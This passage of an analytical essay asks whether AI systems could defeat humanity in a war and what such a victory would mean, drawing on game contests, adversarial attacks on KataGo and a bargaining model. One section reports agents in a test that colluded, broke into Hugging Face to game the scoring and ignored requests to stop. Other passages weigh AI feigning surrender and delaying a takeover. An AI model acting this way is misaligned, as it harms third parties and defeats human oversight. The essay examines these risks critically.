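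Shin had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that in the first game, KataGo upset this plan with its second move, which Shin had never prepared for. He thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. He kept his lead into the middle of the game, then lost a fight along the lower side and eventually resigned.

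In the second game KataGo chose a long, intricate opening sequence, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake. This settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate the position. Shin later decided to split a large group of KataGo's stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* quotes him as saying that he would not have risked it if he had been short of time. He won the game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

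Three games are a small sample. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been only 30 percent, he would still have had a 22 percent chance of winning the series. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. But the match suggests that some experts had badly overestimated the handicap he needed, even though they had seen ten years of games between people and programs. That is far more evidence than anyone would have before a war with AI systems.

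Handicap games in Go also show that a head start can make up for a large difference in skill. At the beginning of a war, people would hold the power stations, the factories and most of the weapons, which might be a bigger advantage than two stones in Go. Nobody knows how large a difference in skill this would offset. Go players can estimate how many points a stone is worth because they have seen the same position thousands of times, but there is no such experience of wars between people and AI systems.

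Shin thought that KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", in that it took no desperate risks even when it was behind. This is to be expected, because such programs generally choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply about as well as they would, so they rate a trap that only a person would fall into as worthless. An AI system with a better model of how people play might set the trap. The commentator Park Jung-sang, also a top professional, gave some of the credit to the decade that players had spent training with machines. Without that, he thought, even three stones would have been difficult.

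### How the rules decide the result

Shin's match was close because the organizers agreed to make it close. The rules influenced other contests just as much, but their influence was harder to see.

In January 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each at StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time, so speed matters. AlphaStar gave fewer orders per minute than its opponents on average, but in battles it could give short bursts of orders faster and more precisely than any person could. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. When DeepMind tried a version that had to use the camera, one of the same professionals beat it. Later that year DeepMind kept the camera and limited the program to 22 actions in any five seconds. The new version ranked above 99.8 percent of active players,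 but that rank does not put it beyond the reach of the best professionals.

Air combat had a similar problem. In August 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held a simulated dogfight in which a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator always gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, whereas a real pilot has to keep looking for the other aircraft and can lose sight of it. The program also won by firing during head-on passes, which safety rules forbid in training. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force flew a real AI-controlled jet against a crewed F-16, but they did not announce a winner.

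Drone racing gives the machine fewer such advantages, because the drone has to navigate with only the sensors and computer it carries. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich raced its autonomous drone, Swift, against three human champions, who flew by watching video from their own drones. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. That is close to even, since a racer exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 15 about a fifth of the time. Swift lost mostly by crashing, and the team had tested it on a single indoor track in steady light. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, with only one forward-facing camera, beat human champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi.

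The clearest measurement of how much a rule matters comes from outside games. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the persuasion study mentioned earlier, participants discussed a political question by text with either a human or an AI system, without being told which. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

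The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results, and they stayed 4.1 points behind the AI systems.

But the AI systems had been writing almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In another version of the experiment, the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

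So the best human persuaders and the AI were equally persuasive per message, and the AI won because its speed isn't normally restricted. The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted most of the difference in persuasion. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. People and AI systems of "comparable ability" can still differ in speed, and in a war no researcher would slow the AI systems down.

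An advantage in persuasion may also matter less than it seems. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a test of charitable giving, talking to the AI increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on new donations. Everyone in the study was also talking to a stranger. AI systems that recruited human helpers in a war would have to keep them loyal for longer than one conversation, against the advice of people the helpers already trusted.

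### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Shin needed a head start to beat KataGo, but much weaker players have beaten it without one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to defeat KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also query the copy for its response to any position. The attacker used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and learned to win more than 97 percent of games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

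Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the rules in use gave the attacker more points. They then blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which found a real weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large part of the board. Searching more positions helps KataGo only partly. The attacker still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

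The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go so badly in general that amateurs beat it easily. A single strength score can't describe these results. The contest success functions give better odds to the side with the higher score, so the attacker would need a higher score than KataGo, KataGo a higher score than the amateurs, and the amateurs a higher score than the attacker, which is impossible. A forecaster who relied on KataGo's rating would have been almost certain that KataGo would beat the attacker, and would have been wrong nearly every time.

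People can learn the trick as well. Human experts have used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, with no computer to help them during the game. (Nothing in the reports of Shin's games suggests that he used it.)

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others:

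- Training on examples. The improved KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But a new attacker beat one version in 91 percent of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. After the developers had added that trick to the training too, another attacker went back to a larger ring and won 56 percent of games, even when KataGo examined over 65,000 positions per move.
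- An arms race. The researchers trained an attacker, then a defender to beat it, then a new attacker, for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker then beat it in 81 percent of games, after training with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power.
- A different kind of neural network. The ring attack beat this one too, so the original design of the network was probably not to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays mostly against itself and so never meets an opponent who thinks differently.

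The defenses did help somewhat. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the same work, notes that the new attacks were harder to find and took more computing power. The fresh attacker in the arms race also did much worse when the defender had more time to calculate.

This is probably the most encouraging result for people in the record, because it shows that a side can be far stronger in general and still lose to a specific trick. Its value in a war is less certain. Wang and colleagues needed an opponent that never changed and would play as many practice games as they liked. A trick that worked on an old copy of a model might fail against systems that had kept learning, and people might get only one chance to use it. Machines could also search for blind spots in people by the same method, practicing on human behavior, though a trick that worked on one person might fail on another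 because people differ more than copies of KataGo do.

### Strategic tension in human and computer chess

In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between the chess programs Stockfish and Leela to see whether machines fight differently from people, apart from being better or worse at it. They treated each position as a network. Two pieces are linked if one can capture or protect the other, and a piece is linked to an empty square if it could recapture an enemy piece that moved there.

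They defined tension as the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, of the table that records these links. When every piece has the same number of links, tension equals that number. Six pieces in a ring, each linked to its two neighbors, have a tension of 2, and six pieces all linked to one another have a tension of 5. In general, the number of paths of $n$ steps through the network grows roughly as $\lambda_1^n$. High tension therefore means that one capture can set off many others and a small mistake can spread across the board.

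Tension peaked higher in human games, usually while the players were still following openings they had studied. After that the grandmasters traded pieces and simplified the position, while the programs kept more pieces on the board and let the tension fall more slowly. Human players with higher ratings or more time to think sustained more tension in total. Grandmasters may simplify because people can't calculate accurately in very complicated positions for hours, a limit the programs don't share.

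If AI systems handled real crises this way, they might leave many threats unresolved for a long time, including some that people would settle. That could be good for peace, because an unresolved threat is not yet a war, or it could make any mistake much worse. Cerioli and colleagues raise the possibility of more complex international standoffs, but say "direct extrapolation requires caution" because real conflicts involve hidden information and chance.

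The main comparison doesn't show what happens when a person plays a program, because the grandmasters played other grandmasters and the programs played other programs. The programs were also much stronger, and the measure can't clearly separate a machine's style from that of any very strong player. But a further comparison at equal ratings still found a difference in how people and programs balanced attack and defense. High tension isn't by itself a sign of skill, since players who chose their moves at random had the most. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) applies a similar measure to Go, using KataGo's estimates of who will own each part of the board in place of captures.

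### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and the agents were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers.

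The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. OpenAI's staff found the agents after an alert on July 19 and linked them to Hugging Face the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company stopped the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible. The agents had been trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain, so they gained nothing from the attempt.

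This is weak evidence about a war. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which gave them no reason to keep fighting once the test was over. Most of the time, OpenAI didn't know what they were doing, so no human opponent was trying to beat them. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards for the test. It controlled the computers on which the agents ran and could end the conflict by stopping the test, so the two sides were not equals.

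It is better evidence on the narrower question of whether AI agents would work together at all. Karnofsky had assumed that they would, and here hundreds did so without instructions. Some risked their own tasks to get information for the others. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, much as one would expect of a large group with no settled chain of command. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. That may well be right as a judgment about safety, even if the incident provides little evidence about who would win.

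### What these contests leave out

Supplies hardly matter in most of these contests. In chess, both sides start with sixteen pieces, and neither can build more or run out of food. The organizers provide the machine's electricity, which in a war would mean depending on the enemy for power. Winning does the winner no harm, so no game can end with both sides ruined.

Nearly all of the contests also have just two sides, and nobody can switch sides or recruit allies. The board game Diplomacy is an exception, since its seven players make and break alliances. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played it anonymously in an online league and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It negotiated with people who had no particular reason to unite against it. In a real conflict, people who knew that a machine was trying to take everything they owned would presumably treat it differently.

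The rules of a game also set the players' goal. In chess, both players accept that checkmate ends the game. In a war, each side decides for itself what is worth fighting for and can change its mind as its losses mount. The two sides can also make peace by dividing what they are fighting over, whereas Kasparov and Deep Blue could not have ended a game by dividing the board. Skill at reaching a fixed goal may therefore be a poor guide to skill at choosing one, or at knowing when to settle.

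Finally, players in a game can't change the rules to suit themselves. AlphaStar could not refuse the limit on its actions, and a chess player who is losing to a computer may not switch it off. In a war, people would certainly try to shut the machines down, and the machines would look for conditions in which their speed counted most, so much of the struggle would be over the conditions of the fight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given a test with rules, and they responded by breaking into the systems of a company that had no part in the test.

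## Whether a machine victory would mean anything

No rule like checkmate decides a war, and people who study war have long disagreed about what it takes to win one.

The most influential answer comes from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, whose book *On War* appeared in 1832. He defined war as force that one side uses to make the other do its will, and he treated winning battles as only a means for a government to get what it went to war for and then make peace. He warned that even the outcome of a whole war may not be final, because the losers may regard it as a passing misfortune and wait for a chance to undo it.

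A side can destroy the enemy's forces without achieving its aim, or achieve its aim and then lose what it gained. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, but American troops were still fighting insurgents in Iraq years later. The Allies got most of what they wanted from Germany in 1919, but Britain and France were at war with it again twenty years later.

AI systems that disabled every army on Earth but then ran out of electricity would not have won, because they could not impose terms on anyone. People who deleted every copy of an AI system they could find would have won for the moment, but one hidden copy might restart the war.

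Clausewitz thought that victory in a single battle had three parts: the losers suffer more physical damage, lose heart, and openly admit defeat by giving up their aims. Copies of an AI system might never lose heart. Their admission of defeat might also be unreliable, since a misaligned system that expected deletion would have good reason to pretend that it had given up, and the victors might have no check comparable to counting a surrendered army's rifles.

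In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) points out that people invented every existing theory of war, and suggests that an advanced AI might develop concepts of war that people could not understand. Such an AI might not treat a surrender or a treaty as ending the conflict. This is speculative, and AI systems that learned from human writing would at least know what people mean by surrender.

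### A victory that nobody enforces

In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1993) recalls a story he read as a child about an advanced civilization that had outlawed war. When two of its societies competed for supremacy, they played chess, and the winner won the war and apparently the spoils. Kurzweil remarks that the story left out how anyone enforced the result.

The bargaining model of war shows why enforcement is a problem. If a real war had even odds and would destroy a fifth of the resources, as in the earlier example, each society could expect 40 percent from fighting. A society that staked everything on a game of chess and lost would do better to ignore the result and fight, because its army would be as strong as before. The two societies could safely stake only 20 percent of the resources, so that the loser would still have the 40 percent it could expect from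 a war.

Kurzweil imagines that future societies might let their machines fight each other instead, preferably somewhere remote like outer space. Unlike the loser of a chess game, the losing society would have to submit, because it would have lost its machine defenders. But this works only if the machines were the losers' only protection, and he concedes that nothing guarantees that weapons will fight only other weapons. In a war between people and AI systems, people who had lost all their robots might still be able to cut off the electricity, and AI systems that had lost all theirs might still have hidden copies of themselves.

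A machine might also win by the wrong measure. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) considered machines that would learn to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since they could not get enough practice in real wars. Wiener thought that if the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the country's survival. An AI system that fought for itself could make the same mistake if it had learned its tactics in games whose scoring did not match its own goals.

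Even if the machines destroyed the human forces, got what they had fought for and kept it, some people would deny that this was a real victory, or that it was worth anything. They may mean that it would not matter to the machines, that it would not matter much to the defeated humans, or that it would have no value from an impartial standpoint.

### A winner that feels nothing

The computer scientist David Gelernter, quoted in Mind Matters (2019), wrote that Deep Blue can win at chess, "but not because it wants to", and that winning does not make it happy. The philosopher John Searle argued in *I Married a Computer*, a 1999 review for The New York Review of Books, that Deep Blue had not really been playing chess.

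Their remarks suggest that a player wins in the full sense only if it understands the contest and cares how it ends, and that computers neither understand nor care about anything. If both premises are true, a defeat of humanity by AI systems would have no winner, much as nobody wins when a flood drives everyone out of a town.

Searle supports the claim that computers understand nothing by describing how Deep Blue worked. It examined 200 million positions per second, scored the positions it reached using about 8,000 factors, by IBM's account, and chose the move that led to the highest score. Its symbols could equally well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. Searle then imagines a man who knows nothing about chess, alone in a locked room with a rule book. People pass him meaningless symbols, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he will win chess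 games without knowing that he is playing. Searle concludes that a computer cannot understand chess just by running a program, because the man runs the same program and does not understand it. (This is a variant of his better-known Chinese Room, in which the man answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language.)

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that the man is only a small part of the system. The understanding would lie in the whole pattern of rules and notes, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle answered that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, the whole system cannot either.

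In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1999) estimated that a person following such rules by hand might need 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what a process like that could understand. Moravec also proposed that a machine able to attribute beliefs and feelings to others could attribute them to itself, and would then have an inner life.

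In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. A machine may think even if each of its steps is mindless, since a single neuron does nothing intelligent either. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

These replies weaken Searle's argument without showing that any machine feels anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would make conscious computers unlikely. In the same year, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking AI systems for features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important, on the working assumption that the right kind of computation could be enough for consciousness. The philosopher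 Tom McClelland argued that people may never be able to tell whether a machine is conscious. In a document published in January 2026 to guide the character of its Claude models, Anthropic described their moral status as uncertain. This research does not justify certainty that victorious machines would feel nothing.

AI systems might win even if they felt nothing, because winning may not require feelings. When Kasparov blocked one line of play, Deep Blue calculated another that might still win. Floodwater, by contrast, does not search for another way into a town when sandbags turn it away. Mohseni's model of bargaining between people and AI systems uses a similar standard, treating a population's preferences as a summary of what its members reliably do, whatever their inner states may be. By this standard, a side wins if it brings about what it was pursuing while others try to stop it.

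People accept that France can win a war and a company can win a lawsuit, although neither feels anything apart from what its citizens or employees feel. AI systems could win in the same sense even if they were unconscious. But a French victory can be good for French people, while there might be nobody on the side of unconscious AI systems for whom victory was good.

In 2014 Searle went further, writing that superintelligent computers could not rise up and kill people by themselves, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work* objected that Searle had not shown that computers lack motivation in the sense relevant to danger. The objection seems right. About 700 AI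 agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company had to deal with the attack whether or not the agents felt anything.

The human's loss is equally real. A journalist who met Kasparov in 1999 found him still furious about his match against Deep Blue, and remarked in the Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* that the machine had caused him a torment it could never suffer itself. Most defeats by machines are easier to bear because people lose nothing they need. The philosopher Tim van Gelder observes in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997) that people lose to arcade games and pocket chess computers thousands of times a day and hardly notice.

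Searle compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that could carry a football past any human tackler. He thought neither machine had much significance for people who play these games. He may have been right about the games, but if the two football teams had been playing for their homes, the players beaten by the robot would have lost theirs.

### Whether the victory would belong to the builders

Searle thought that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov similarly called Deep Blue's win a human achievement by IBM's team. He wrote that Deep Blue was only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock, though that did not make him feel any better about losing.

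Someone might say the same about a war. On this view, everything a machine does would come from what people put into it, and a victory belongs to the people whose work produced it, so a machine victory over humanity would be humanity's own achievement, even if an unwelcome one.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote in a reply to Wiener that *Science* published in September 1960 that a machine "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's intentions or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Today in Science History reproduces part of the reply in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*.

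Wiener argued that machines can go beyond their designers' limitations, and that people may not understand what a machine is doing until it is too late to intervene. One of his examples was a checkers program, written by Samuel, that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could clearly outplay Samuel.

Samuel could answer that he had still given the program its goal, which was to win at checkers. That answer is fair for checkers but much less convincing for a misaligned AGI, whose goals may differ from what its developers intended. Developers train today's language models on examples and feedback instead of writing down each rule the models follow, and then have to test the models to find out how they behave. If such a system went to war with its developers, it would be odd to say that it was carrying out their intentions.

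The claim about credit has problems too, because if help from others invalidates Deep Blue's win in 1997, it also invalidates Kasparov's in 1996. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett concedes that Deep Blue's designers did much of its analysis beforehand, but points out that Kasparov also benefited from an enormous amount of work by earlier players, coaches and authors.

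The people who build an AI system can be responsible for its victory without sharing in it. Wiener recalls the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it. The apprentice caused the flood, but it was not a success for him. AI systems that imposed their terms on everyone would also impose them on the engineers who built them. Those engineers would bear much of the blame and could claim at most their technical skill as an achievement. They would share in the victory only if the AI systems had obeyed them, and the conflict would then have been a war between groups of people.

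### Luck between equals

If the two sides were equal, luck might decide the war. Equal players in a symmetric zero-sum game provably have the same expected payoff, so when one of them wins, the cause must be something other than general superiority. A machine victory would then not show that machines were better than people.

This is correct if everyone knows that the sides are equal. Before a real war nobody would know that, so the result would be some evidence about whether they were. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the sides are exactly equal, a 25 percent chance that the machines are better, and a 25 percent chance that people are better. Suppose also that the better side would win 80 percent of the time, and that the machines then win the war.

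| Possibility | Probability before the war | Probability after a machine victory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sides are equal | 50% | 50% |
| The machines are better | 25% | 40% |
| People are better | 25% | 10% |

The victory does not make equality any less likely, but the machines are now four times as likely as people to be the better side. If the two sides could fight again from the same starting position, the observer should give the machines a 59 percent chance of winning, up from 50. One war between near equals would therefore be only slight evidence that the winner was superior. It would also suggest that the winner was not much worse than the loser, because a far weaker side seldom gets close enough for luck to matter.

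A win that looks lucky may also come from knowing a particular opponent. Wiener notes that Admiral Nelson knew how inexperienced the continental navies were, and so took risks that would have been unwise against an ideal enemy. Machines that beat people this way would have shown that they understood people well. They might still lose to another opponent, as KataGo did to a much weaker program that exploited its blind spot.

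A lucky victory would still mean something, because governments go to war to get something or to keep it. A chess match is different, since its purpose is more or less to find out who is better. In 1281 a typhoon wrecked much of a Mongol fleet that was invading Japan. The storm helped keep Japan independent, even though it did not make the Japanese better fighters than the Mongols.

Luck matters if the winner claims a right to rule. Some Japanese came to regard the typhoon that wrecked the Mongol invasion fleet in 1281 as proof that the gods protected their country, but the storm was poor evidence for that. AI systems that won by luck could not cite their victory as evidence that they were fit to govern. Even if they won entirely through skill, the victory would show only that they were good at war.

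### A winner that needs the loser

If machines depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs, destroying people might leave the machines unable to keep what they had won. Mohseni's model shows when this is true.

The model divides one unit of resources, with a share $x$ for people and the rest for the AI. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a share $\bar{x}$, which keeps their labor, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction $\theta$, its degree of independence. With $\kappa$ for its capability, meaning its output per unit of resources at full productivity, the AI achieves

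$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa\,(1-x) & \text{if } x \ge \bar{x},\\ \kappa\,\theta\,(1-x) & \text{if } x < \bar{x}. \end{cases}$$

Suppose that the AI would keep 30 percent of its productivity without people, and that people need 20 percent of the resources to sustain it fully. Measured in units of the AI's capability, $\kappa$, the AI would get $1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$ if it took everything and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ if it left people their 20 percent. Destroying humanity would therefore lose it more than half of what it could have had. Since $\kappa$ multiplies both figures, a much more intelligent AI that was equally dependent on people would lose the same proportion.

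As the AI becomes more independent, the advantage of sharing disappears:

| Productivity the AI keeps without people | Output if it takes everything | Output if it leaves people 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Even an AI that depended heavily on people might accept a temporary loss. Suppose it destroyed humanity now and needed ten years to build all the robots and factories required to run without people. For those ten years it would get 0.3 per year instead of the 0.8 it would get by sharing. After that it would get 1.0 per year, and it would take another 25 years to recover what it had lost. But an AI that could wait would avoid the loss by sharing for ten years while it built the robots and factories, and then taking everything. If people saw this coming, they would have a reason for preventive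 war.

Destruction is also only one kind of victory. An AI that subjugated people could keep them working for it, and its victory would not be self-defeating. Mohseni measures human welfare by

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where $s$ is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and $s = 1$, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI doubles that productivity but people get only 20 percent of the resources, their welfare is about 0.33. They would need half of the resources to be as well off as before. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power could leave them the 20 percent, and they would accept if fighting would make them even worse off. So the AI's need for people gives it a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily a reason to treat them well.

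Mohseni concludes that people lose their leverage once the AI no longer needs them and they can no longer seriously harm it. He considers the objection that people would still have a comparative advantage, meaning that the AI would gain by leaving some tasks to them even if it were better at all of them. He replies that what people add must be worth more than the resources they need. If the AI keeps 90 percent of its productivity without them, they add at most 10 percent, which is too little if they need half of the resources to live as well as before. Competition between AI systems for human partners could raise the human share, but not above that 10 percent.

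Biology has examples of both outcomes. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, were once independent organisms. They survive because their hosts still need them. Most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which controls them. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring another way to do their essential work.

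Without leverage, people would have to rely on the AI's concern for them. If the AI is fully independent, people can be as well off as before only if the weight $\alpha$ that it gives to human welfare satisfies

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H},$$

where $x_h$ is the share of resources that people need for this and $b_H$ is their welfare before AI. If they need 20 percent, the AI must give human welfare a weight of at least 0.24 when $\kappa$ is 1, 0.76 when it is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. The exact figures depend on arbitrary units. They rise because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for every acre or kilowatt it leaves to people.

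This assumes that the AI can always use more resources, and that the share people need does not shrink as fast as capability grows. If AI made people's own resources more productive at the same pace, the required weight in these examples would stay at 0.24. Mohseni also discusses Barnett's argument that an AI has less reason to harm people if it does not need them. He accepts that such an AI might leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. But it might still outbid them for land and energy without attacking them.

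The claim that a machine victory would defeat itself is therefore strongest when the machines depend most on people. At parity, AI systems would probably still need people to run the plants that make their chips, so exterminating people could well be a disastrous mistake, though dominating them might not be. The claim also assumes that the machines' goal is to keep producing something. An AI that fought only to prevent one particular event could achieve that aim even if it ran out of power a month later.

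### A world with nobody to enjoy it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a society with economic and technological marvels but no conscious beings to benefit from them. He calls it a "Disneyland with no children". He worried that competition among digital minds could lead to such a society, because it might favor efficient minds and consciousness might not be efficient. A war would have much the same result if unconscious machines destroyed humanity and every other creature that can feel.

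The argument that such a victory would be worthless assumes that only conscious beings can make a world valuable and that none would be left. Some philosophers reject the first assumption. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either, though few have found this convincing. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because the machines might be conscious and might have no reason to destroy all the animals.

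Some people would welcome machine successors. In *Mind Children* (1988) and later work, Moravec argues that people should regard intelligent machines as their descendants. The machines would inherit human culture as children do, and in his view they would offer humanity its best long-term future. He thinks people should give the machines every advantage and step aside when people have nothing more to contribute. In *Higher Games*, Dennett asks why it would not be just as nice to think that people might build "brainchildren" more wonderful than their biological children, but he doesn't suggest that these should replace anyone.

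Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. He explained why in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no single authority or agreed plan that could prevent succession, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. He also argued that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power over time.

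If all of this is true, it shows that succession is likely, not that it would be good. The tendency of the most intelligent agents to gain power also would not favor machines that were only as intelligent as people. Sutton adds that people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. But that choice would not change what the machines did to anyone, or whether their lives were worth living.

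On Cold Takes, Karnofsky answers a milder version of this view, that it might be fine, or even good, if AI systems defeated humanity, since they may have rights too. He accepts that they may have rights and would like a compromise that respected them. But he does not expect one from AI systems that could defeat people entirely. He expects those systems to run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, which might not include beauty or preventing suffering.

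Consciousness alone would not answer Karnofsky's worry. Suppose, in another invented example, that humanity's future has a value of 1. There is a 20 percent chance that the victorious machines are conscious, in which case their lives have a total value of 10 because there are so many of them. Otherwise their world is worth 0. The expected value of a machine victory is then 2, so an observer who only adds up well-being should prefer the machines to win. If conscious machines were as likely to be miserable, with a value of minus 10, as happy, the expected value would fall to zero. Nobody knows any of these figures, and the calculation leaves out the wrong done to everyone the machines killed.

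Some philosophers doubt that people should judge such a war impartially. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without human beings. He thought the right response to a person who agreed with the aliens would be to ask, "Whose side are you on?" On this view, people could admit that the machines' victory would be good for the machines, and perhaps for the universe, and still have good reason to fight.

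Moravec's comparison of machines to children fits a peaceful succession much better than a war. Parents usually hope that their children will outlive them and care about some of the same things, but they do not expect their children to kill them. AI systems that shared people's values closely enough to be good heirs would have little reason to go to war with them. Systems that fought and won such a war would probably have goals that conflicted with human goals more than those of most AI systems, so they are unlikely to be the successors Moravec had in mind.
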